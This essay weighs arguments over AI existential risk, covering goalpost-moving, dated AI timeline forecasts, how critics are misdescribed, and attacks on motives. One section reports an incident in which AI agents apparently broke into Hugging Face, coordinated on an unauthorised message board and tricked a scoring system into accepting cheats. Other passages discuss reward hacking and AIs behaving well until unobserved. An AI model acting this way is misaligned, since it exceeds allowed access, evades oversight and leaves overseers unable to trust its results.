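This theory is also hard to refute before a catastrophe. An AI that behaves well counts as evidence that the method works, and so does one that behaves badly until its developers fix it. Only a problem that nobody could fix would clearly refute the theory, and that problem might be the catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues could offer a fair test by saying that they would lose confidence if each new generation of AI had worse problems than the last, despite the fixes, but they don't propose this in the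 essay.

Engineers have made many technologies safer by developing them gradually, which gives the critics one advantage. Proponents accept this record but doubt that it applies to machines that may one day resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such machines to young dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

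Yudkowsky argues more carefully in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a parable from March 2024. A spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated tells people to ignore abstract theories and look at the fact that everybody who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144 per cent of their money two years later. The Epistemologist objects that this is not how empiricism works. In a Ponzi scheme, the organiser pays early investors with later investors' money, so the returns look excellent until the new money runs out. The past payments are real, but they support a forecast only if you assume that whatever produced them will continue, and you need some theory of the business to judge whether it will.

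Some readers thought the parable mocked AI optimists by comparing them to fraudsters. A more serious objection was that we know from common sense what kind of business Bankman runs, whereas people disagree about what kind of thing future AI is. The parable is a good answer to anyone who thinks past behaviour alone settles the matter, but it does not show that AI resembles a Ponzi scheme more than an aeroplane. The Ponzi theory, unlike the prophecy without a date, does make a prediction before the collapse, namely that an auditor who opens the books will find that Bankman never invested the money. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can yet inspect an AI in this way, because nobody understands what inside it produces the friendly behaviour.

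Some people on the forum defended proponents' use of theory more directly. They argued that if someone can show that a more capable AI could fool its trainers by behaving well until they stopped watching, that is a reason for concern even if no current model could do it. One of them also complained that critics say there is no evidence, then call the setting artificial when researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory. This complaint is justified when the researchers wanted only to show that the behaviour was possible, but it doesn't help a proponent who needs to show that the behaviour is likely.

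### The break-in at Hugging Face

Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI said the agents had acted on their own to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

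Two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group, then spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats. The same report describes one agent that refused to take part after concluding that another was doing something malicious.

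Proponents can read this as the kind of unusual case that Yudkowsky and Soares said would be revealing. The agents pursued something their developers did not want, coordinated without permission and attacked an outside company. Like Russell's coffee robot, they did not need malice or an urge to dominate to act this way. The case is a clear counterexample to the optimistic conclusion, drawn from everyday use, that AIs don't secretly work together against their developers' wishes.

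Barnett and colleagues can reply that their sentence is still true, since the agents were trying to get a better score and not to kill anyone. They had also named reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted, as one of the most plausible risks from AI. Cheating on a test is a very human kind of misbehaviour. And people noticed the problem and investigated it, which is how safety improves according to the theory of gradual correction.

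Neither side can claim much credit for predicting the break-in. A commenter on the forum had already warned against praising MIRI for foreseeing reward hacking, because researchers knew about it before MIRI existed. In a paper from 1998, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles. Since both sides expected AIs to cheat, the break-in should not change anyone's view much. If an incident like this had an 80 per cent chance of happening by 2026 under the risk theory and a 50 per cent chance under its rival, someone who began with even odds should now put the risk theory at about 62 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because neither side wrote down a probability beforehand.

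The scale of the break-in is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain than the cheating. Their theory requires people to catch problems while they are still small enough to fix, and in this case the agents had already attacked another company's systems. Whether developers can train this behaviour away will be better evidence than the incident. If they can, and it stays away in more capable models, including when the models have no sign that anyone is testing them, we should have less confidence in the risk theory. We should have less confidence in the theory of gradual correction if the behaviour keeps coming back in forms that are harder to detect.

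## Have proponents moved the goalposts?

Moving the goalposts means changing what would refute a claim, without admitting the change, after somebody has met the original test. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that it will snow by Wednesday, and it doesn't. She would be moving the goalposts if she then said that she only ever meant it would be a snowy winter. But she might say on Thursday that she misjudged the speed of the cold front and now gives snow by Sunday a 30 per cent chance. That would be an honest revision, because her first forecast had a date, she admits that it failed, and she has become less confident.

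Critics often say that as one premise of the old case for AI existential risk becomes doubtful, proponents find another and go on expecting disaster. Checking this charge means asking whether the earlier claim was specific and dated, whether proponents acknowledged the change, and whether their confidence changed too. The answers can differ. For example, someone may openly give up an argument and stay just as sure of its conclusion, which is harder to judge than a plain denial that anything changed.

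### What changed after *Superintelligence*

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, working at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford, compared Bostrom's 2014 book with what proponents were saying five years later. Bostrom's argument, as Adamczewski describes it, treats alignment as the source of the danger, assumes that AI's abilities will jump suddenly, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. The argument uses this jump to explain how one AI could get far enough ahead of all the others to take over, why people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and how an AI could hide bad goals until it was strong enough to act on them. If progress were gradual, weaker AIs would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

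By 2019 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the sudden jump in AI capabilities from the argument but kept the worry about alignment. They argued that if companies deploy misaligned AIs throughout the economy, human values will gradually lose their influence over the future. This requires only that AIs in general surpass people, not that one AI surpass the rest. Other proponents had moved away from alignment altogether, worrying that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode things people value. Adamczewski found that proponents had generally argued for these newer dangers in less detail.

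Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, noticed the same variety at a conference in January 2019. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), on his blog Thinking Complete, he listed six arguments and said that one could believe any of them without the others:

- An AI that single-mindedly maximises a badly chosen goal would be dangerous.
- Developers may not be able to make an AI adopt the goal they have chosen.
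- Developers may build very powerful AI with methods like today's before anyone knows how to make such systems safe.
- Even wise and kind people might choose badly if AI gave them enormous power in strange situations.
- Careless or malicious people may misuse AI.
- AI will change the world so much that it is worth trying to steer the change, whatever the details.

Ngo thought this list was a mildly bad sign. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, he wrote, its members may be reasoning towards what they already want to believe. But he also gave an innocent explanation. People who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have had several quite different reasons, some of which would look silly today, and still have been right to worry.

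One of the field's early participants replied that some of the "new" arguments were old. Yudkowsky had written about flaws in human judgement long before, and early writers wanted a single AI in charge partly because they feared competition between many AIs. Ngo apologised for seeming to accuse early writers, and listed what he thought had changed over the decade. Researchers talked less about an AI improving itself and more about what would happen as hardware grew, and more of them expected gradual progress. Some had also criticised the old argument that any advanced AI would become an insatiable maximiser.

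He saw three possible explanations. Newcomers might have rejected the old arguments and supplied their own, the original proponents might have changed their minds, or readers might have misunderstood the old arguments, so that only the emphasis had changed. He thought either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

In July 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at the same Oxford institute, reviewed the older arguments in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He doubted that a single system's abilities would jump. If progress is smoother, he argued, important AIs will fail in small ways before any AI can fail in a way that destroys the world, so people should at least know about the problem. He didn't think knowing about it would solve it, and gave climate change as an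 example of a danger people saw coming and still handled badly.

Garfinkel also attacked the inference that if most possible AI designs are dangerous, the one people build will probably be dangerous too. An aeroplane with 100 windows that can be open or shut has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, only one of which has every window shut, yet nobody expects to fly with a window open. He argued that the danger depends on whether the process that produces AI tends to select harmless designs. He had more sympathy for the newer arguments but said that many came down to "a couple of blog posts", and that he would not feel comfortable advising people to spend millions or change careers on that basis alone. He still supported the field's growth, because few people worked on the problem and there were plausible ways to help.

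### Did confidence move too?

Bostrom's premise of a sudden jump was fairly specific, but it had no date. It concerned an AI nobody had built, so nothing that happened by 2019 could have refuted it. Proponents who dropped it did so because they found it implausible or unnecessary, not because it had failed a test. They hardly hid the change, since Adamczewski, Ngo and Garfinkel were all insiders.

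A sceptic in a later discussion asked why researchers would need new arguments if the old ones were sound. Someone answered that describing a problem Bostrom didn't mention is no evidence that he was wrong. That is true when researchers add an argument, but dropping the jump is evidence that he was wrong, because his conclusion was supposed to follow partly from it.

The evidence is mixed on whether proponents have become less confident. Some began to claim less. According to Adamczewski, Christiano and Grace seemed undecided whether the harms they described were existential, and the harms from misuse, war and competition rarely were. One sceptic who worked on AI safety had the impression that researchers had grown more optimistic as more of them came to expect gradual progress. But another participant, who defended estimates above 70 or 80 per cent, accepted that deep learning made it more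 likely that roughly human-level AIs would exist for a few years before much stronger ones. They said this "doesn't affect my p(doom) much", because they saw no way to use those years to prevent disaster. On balance they thought deep learning had raised the risk, since nobody can see what goes on inside the systems it produces.

This position is consistent, but without the jump, it needs another explanation for why people with years to practise on weaker systems wouldn't learn. One reader of Adamczewski's study suggested that a misaligned AI could be useful enough to keep in service even after people noticed the fault, which could be hard to fix. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help with alignment. Both stories are possible, but they require people to keep failing at a problem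 they can see. Bostrom's version did not require this, so someone who replaces it with one of these stories should become at least a little less sure of the conclusion.

### Undefeatable arguments

1a3orn, who had argued with Bensinger about training and preferences, makes a more general accusation in "On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom". 1a3orn argues that belief in doom survives because believers have many different arguments, so refuting any one changes nothing. Gyges summarises the essay with approval in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, writing that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is "a compelling meme" than because any particular argument convinces them.

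Having several arguments is not in itself suspicious. Suppose there are five independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If a critic shows that one of the five is impossible, it falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. The believer is right to go on worrying, but should worry less. If one route instead has a 40 per cent chance and the other four have 2 per cent each, ruling out a minor one lowers the total by only about one percentage point. But a believer who loses several arguments, including the main one, cannot reasonably keep reporting the same probability.

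The arithmetic also depends on the arguments being separate. If the five are versions of one argument, the total is 10 per cent, not 41. Ngo later added a note to his list saying he now saw the first three arguments, and part of the sixth, as aspects of a single argument about creating a second intelligent species. He no longer counted the fourth as a problem of AI safety. That left about three arguments instead of six, and a critic who refuted the one about a second species would remove most of the list's apparent support.

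Someone who was uneasy about very high estimates of the risk was also suspicious because no community has worked as hard at finding arguments against the danger as proponents have at finding arguments for it. A defender of high estimates replied that this matters less now that the field is older, because an imbalance in effort counts for much more when people are looking for the tenth argument than for the thousandth. The defender agreed, however, that the search for counterarguments had been "shallower", and that people trying to win an argument at the office find different objections from people who work on a question full time. One side's list of arguments may therefore be long partly because people were paid to write it.

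Gyges's main example is FOOM, Yudkowsky's word for an AI that improves itself so fast that a "brain in a box in a basement" overtakes human society. Gyges points out that modern AI needs far too much electricity and hardware to do this in a basement, and that only about five companies do research at the frontier. Anyone who feared disaster partly because of FOOM should therefore fear it less. One proponent who read this agreed that the basement was no longer the standard scenario, but said that newer scenarios, in which companies race each other, still end in doom because nobody knows how to align the AIs. This is the pattern that 1a3orn describes, although this proponent admitted that the premise had changed.

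Gyges goes further and infers from proponents' "lack of change" that they don't base their view on evidence and that "the goalposts will always move." This is too strong. Gyges's own reading list includes a counterexample, a recent paper in which Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence also does harm, because people who might have been saved will die of age and illness in the meantime. Gyges reads it as an attempt to put the genie partway back into the bottle. Other people have changed their minds completely. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* is by a writer who had announced that he was no longer an "AI doomer". After hundreds of people replied, he also changed his mind about one part of his argument.

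Partial changes are probably more common. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a critic complains that the bad arguments assume, among other things, a fast takeoff that conflicts with reality. The critic dismisses every argument they know as bad or weak, but still gives a p(doom) of 2 to 20 per cent, which they call very low. Many proponents who want action give estimates no higher than that.

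Proponents can also change their conclusion while still calling it "doom". Several people answered Gyges by saying that most proponents consider doom likely, not inevitable. Someone objected that this did not answer a critic of *certain* extinction, and accused them of "moving the goalposts back to Possible Extinction or Probable Dystopia". The accusation is fair only against a person who had claimed certainty and then retreated, which is hard to check because "doom" has several meanings. *Varieties of Doom* separates seven layers of meaning, and its writer refused to give a p(doom) in public until he had done so. The outermost layer is a world where machines satisfy every human desire better than other people can. Someone who loses an argument about extinction can keep predicting doom in that sense without appearing to have changed position.

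### Forecasts with dates on them

The AI Futures Project, the research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, makes claims that are much easier to check. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought an intelligence explosion as likely as not, had already moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". Many readers nevertheless took 2027 for the group's central estimate.

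A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less has 2027 as the most likely year, but still expects the event to come later. When newspapers reported around the start of 2026 that the AI Futures Project had postponed the end of humanity, some of them compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this, and concedes that the group had not displayed its old medians prominently. The group is therefore partly responsible for the confusion. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* acknowledges that no one on the team had 2027 as a median, and suggests that the scenario spread because it combined a gripping story with "seemingly-rigorous research".

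The group then published a history of its median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row includes the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 (Kokotajlo), July 2022 (Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
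| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The record shows two people changing their forecasts in both directions and usually giving a reason. Lifland shortened his in 2022 because AI had improved faster than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and lengthened it in July 2025 partly because the group had corrected its model. However, he says he has forgotten exactly why he moved to 2038, and some older entries in the record use slightly different definitions.

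In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they could measure were advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. They had expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5, about a fifth of the expected gain. One critic argued that the average made the scenario look more accurate than it was, because it relied heavily on benchmarks and data centre construction, while the speed-up that AI gave to AI research, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17 per cent of what they had predicted.

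Two months later the forecasts moved the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave an earlier date for when a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had thought. Kokotajlo also changed the test. He had expected that AI would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him. His reason was rather subjective, but he announced the change and said how large it was.

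In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what length of task would be enough, or whether any length would be. They added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and shortened their forecasts slightly.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision in November, when they changed their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This is roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on copies of it than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. By November, the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

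Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up so soon. They said the model had been wrong and listed possible explanations, but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate was imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A better measurement could therefore push the forecasts back again.

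The November update also complicates Gyges's point about FOOM. According to Ngo, self-improvement had faded from the case for existential risk by 2019. It has since returned, and evaluators now try to measure it inside large companies. Gyges is still right about the basement scenario, but anyone who lowered their estimate of the risk because AI could not speed up its own development now has a reason to raise it.

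These forecasts predict when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will kill anyone. A critic could fairly complain that no date seems to reassure the group, since it urged people to prepare when its dates were moving later and urges a pause now that they are moving earlier. The group would answer that a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2035 was never reassuring.

Other proponents' dated forecasts have also turned out too late rather than too early. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report estimated when computers would be powerful enough to train human-level AI. A 2023 update moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that even 2043 now feels late.

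### Critics' tests

Proponents make the same accusation against critics. They say critics claim AI will never do a particular thing, then pick something else once AI does it.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov a year later.

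Hofstadter had changed what he would count as intelligence, but he said so, and he had a good reason. Ngo, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, starts from the observation that AIs far less general than people expected have solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that chess was a poor test of intelligence. This defence becomes less convincing if someone uses it for every test in turn, but Hofstadter didn't do that. In 2023, after seeing what language models could do, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity.

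In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table, the object on top moves with it, that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. This prediction was wrong: within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. In March 2024, he told Fridman that language models could not understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan, or could do so only "in a very primitive way". That qualification makes the later claim much harder to test. His broader view may still be right, because a machine can describe what happens to a cup on a table without being able to clear the table.

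Taylor Gordon Lunt thought the timeline in *AI 2027* was far too fast, and in 2025 he wrote down his own forecast so that he could gloat at Christmas 2027 if he was right. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* he predicted that by the end of that year AI would not be meaningfully improving itself or have fully automated AI research, and that people would still speak of superintelligence as something in the future. He also expected broad agreement that language models had reached a plateau. Someone from the *AI 2027* side replied that Lunt was mostly saying it would take longer than 2027, that they all agreed, and that he should give the date by which he thought it was 50% likely.

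Lunt has disagreed with Lifland and colleagues since November 2026. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, Lunt will have been wrong. If none does, Lifland and colleagues will need to explain why their forecast missed. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Because they stated that condition beforehand, they can fairly appeal to it, but only if a slowdown happened and was long enough to account for the miss.

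## How critics say they are misdescribed in turn

Barnett spent part of 2023 explaining that he had not made the claim MIRI's writers were refuting. Other critics say proponents wrongly take them to believe that AI is useless or about to stall, that the risk is zero, or that only present harms matter. Proponents also suggest that critics are protecting their incomes. Some of these descriptions are false, but critics have encouraged several of them with their own titles and slogans.

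### Useless, or about to stall

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay arguing that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. Some readers took "normal" to mean unimportant, though the essay had already rejected that reading: "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). That September Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along", and that the title should not "fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics". They expect AI to have profound effects, many as hard to predict as those of cars and social media.

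They don't say who made this mistake, and they take some of the blame. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that readers would not have known from it that the paper offered an alternative to the idea of superintelligence.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters had misread them too. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange, because they predict that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities continue to advance rapidly. A weak new model therefore doesn't support their view any more than a breakthrough would count against it, which makes the view hard to test against anything an AI company announces. They admit, though, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

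The guide calls their thesis "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim", which suggests that anyone who objects must have misunderstood it. But the guide also makes strong claims, including that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined" and that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A proponent who attacks those claims is not misdescribing anyone.

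Narayanan and Kapoor correct only one opponent by name, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. They had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution had never selected for forecasting, so "humans definitely didn't reach the cosmic maximum on the African savannah". Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had ignored their section on why biology does not limit human ability. They argue that ability comes largely from tools and training, and that an expert team with fairly simple software can already get nearly everything out of the available data.

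Alexander missed the point, since the limits of an unaided brain don't determine what a team with computers can do. But Narayanan and Kapoor then caricatured his reply by asking whether he thought they were saying that a savanna-dweller transported to the present could predict elections. By their own account, he had stressed that human performance is not fixed.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a similar complaint about how people describe his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In 2026 he said many people "misremember (or never read)" it, and it was "neither about revenue or AI's potential upper limits". He had earlier told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling, or training ever larger models on ever more data, would not lead to human-level AI. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic tools, which follow explicit rules. He now counts Anthropic's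 programming agent, Claude Code, as such a combination because it can use tools like a code interpreter.

One reader called this a motte and bailey, because Marcus had seemed to say that language models were the wrong approach altogether. Another answered with a passage from 2018 in which Marcus saw no need to abandon deep learning and called it "one tool among many". So Marcus is right that he never dismissed the technology. But he did expect pure language models to slow down, so a proponent who says he predicted a stall is wrong only about its scope. In an earlier defence of the essay, Marcus conceded that it "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", referring to OpenAI's tool for writing research reports.

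LeCun likewise considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he also calls them useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. In slides for a talk at MIT, he wrote that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

### Zero risk

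The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* describes LeCun as the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" (the others are Hinton and Bengio) "to not acknowledge the risks of advanced AI". But in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", so the description is accurate only if "risks" means loss of control.

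In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote up a Twitter argument between LeCun and Yudkowsky, and attributed to LeCun the view that AI posed zero threat. A reader objected that the linked tweet did not say this. Mowshowitz changed the line, though he still thought LeCun had expressed that view many times. The reader suggested that LeCun instead thinks people will see a threat coming and stop.

LeCun's own words make it easy to think he sees no danger. In the same argument he wrote that the worst that could happen was people failing to make AI safe and so not deploying it. Taken literally, this rules out disaster. According to TechSpot, when an interviewer asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he said "that's complete B.S." He was more careful in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, where he said there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems". The fairest summary is probably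 that he expects enough warning to prevent a catastrophe. Proponents can dispute that without claiming that he sees no danger. Other critics give the risk a low probability, and some sceptical forecasters have called even one per cent high.

### Only present harms

One proponent summed up a popular argument as "It's bad to talk about whether future AI algorithms might cause human extinction", because this distracts from the harm AI is doing now, and named Melanie Mitchell as someone who makes it. But in a 2024 interview quoted at length in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell objected to "putting all the focus" on existential threats and called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not say that people shouldn't discuss extinction, or that it would matter less than bias.

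The summary fits other critics better. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses talk of existential risk as "speculative ideology" and says that job losses, bias and concentrated computing power "demand immediate governance". It quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that AI "is already killing us today". The linguist Emily Bender is also more concerned with immediate risks, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

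Critics can put present harms first because they think the danger of extinction from AI is remote or imaginary. If one of them came to believe it was real, they could change their priorities without changing their values. A proponent who says these critics don't care about extinction has mistaken a disagreement about facts for one about values.

### Three arguments rebuilt from interviews

Critics have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where they rarely set out their premises. Swoboda and colleagues tried to supply the premises for three common arguments in a paper published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025.

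The first premise of the Distraction Argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows AI companies to frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

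Swoboda and colleagues find the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what you would expect if the claim were true. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of existential risk increased. They allow that there may be some distraction. Their evidence can't rule out more, because interest in present harms might have grown faster without talk of extinction.

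The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the idea that AI is dangerous only in combination with human limits such as ignorance, carelessness and malice. Swoboda and colleagues set it out as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties can reduce the risk.
3. Therefore, reducing those frailties can reduce the risk.
4. We have other good reasons to reduce them anyway.
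5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend those resources. Swoboda and colleagues reject the fifth premise, because people can work on both problems and may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which frailties matter. They also doubt the first, because several researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still jointly create something dangerous. A defender could call their lack of coordination a frailty, but then every technological accident would involve frailty and the premise would be uninformative.

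According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, gave it access to weapons of mass destruction, and were unable to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe. Pinker's version was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that an AI would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on us as we depend on plants for oxygen.

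Swoboda and colleagues argue that anyone relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence, which could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into weapons systems and copy itself to many places. They consider it more promising to stop before anyone builds one, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Their reply to Richards is weaker, because an AI that makes a fortune by trading can buy chips and electricity, but people still have to produce them. It would therefore have a reason to keep those people alive until machines could replace them.

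### Would the critics accept these versions?

Swoboda and colleagues say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and attribute no premise to any particular person. Their account therefore does not restate anyone's view, and it is only partly a steelman.

Some of the rebuilt arguments improve on the originals. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, reportedly called talk of existential threats a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI. The rebuilt version of her argument is about the effects of that talk, which are easier to check than anyone's intentions. But Gebru might object that it leaves out her accusation that the diversion is deliberate.

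In other places the reconstructed arguments are weaker than the critics' own. Mitchell thought existential risk was very unlikely, but the Distraction Argument doesn't include that as a premise. If the risk is tiny, even a modest distraction from serious present harms is not justified. The Checkpoints argument concludes only that people are *able* to prevent disaster, which Bengio and many other proponents already believe. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was making a stronger claim in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected that people would in fact turn the machines off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse, as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge in a note.

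The Human Frailty argument is the most obvious composite. Hinton's remarks are among those that support it, but he worries about AI escaping human control as well as about rogue politicians misusing it. He would be unlikely to accept the argument's conclusion that loss of control deserves little attention.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) makes such additions easier to spot by reconstructing the argument of one critic, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and labeling each premise as explicit or implicit. For example, Andreessen says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, but the paper labels as implicit the premise that AI destroying humanity is such a claim. He could reject that premise without taking back anything he said.

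None of the critics whose remarks Swoboda and colleagues used appears to have published a reply. Their silence is poor evidence that they agree, especially since the paper does not attribute the arguments to anyone.

### Attacks on motives

When LeCun worked for Meta, several people who disagreed with him quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something if he is paid not to. Critics also question their opponents' motives. Duran (2026) introduces a podcast with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the "apocalyptic storyline" about superintelligence is "a massive marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power".

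Someone who attacks a motive may describe the claim perfectly but never answer it. That is a different fault from the straw man, which misstates the claim and can be corrected with an accurate quotation. Suppose a dentist who earns money from fillings tells you that you need one. Her income is a good reason to ask for an X-ray, but you can't tell from it whether you have a cavity.

Motives matter when someone asks to be believed on their word alone. "Don't listen to CEOs," LeCun said in May 2026, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. Fortune (2026) reported this mainly as a response to warnings about jobs, a subject on which CEOs often make forecasts with little evidence. But LeCun has a commercial interest too, since his new company, AMI Labs, is betting on an alternative to language models and has raised over $1 billion.

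People can also find a motive for anything a person says. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that LeCun has left Meta and still calls fears of extinction wrong. His salary there can't be the whole explanation, but anyone looking for another motive can now point to AMI Labs. Heads of other AI companies with just as much at stake have said publicly that they are worried. Swoboda and colleagues argue against the marketing theory, observing that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products and that a company that talks about extinction invites regulation. These points make the theory less likely but don't refute it, since investors may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful".

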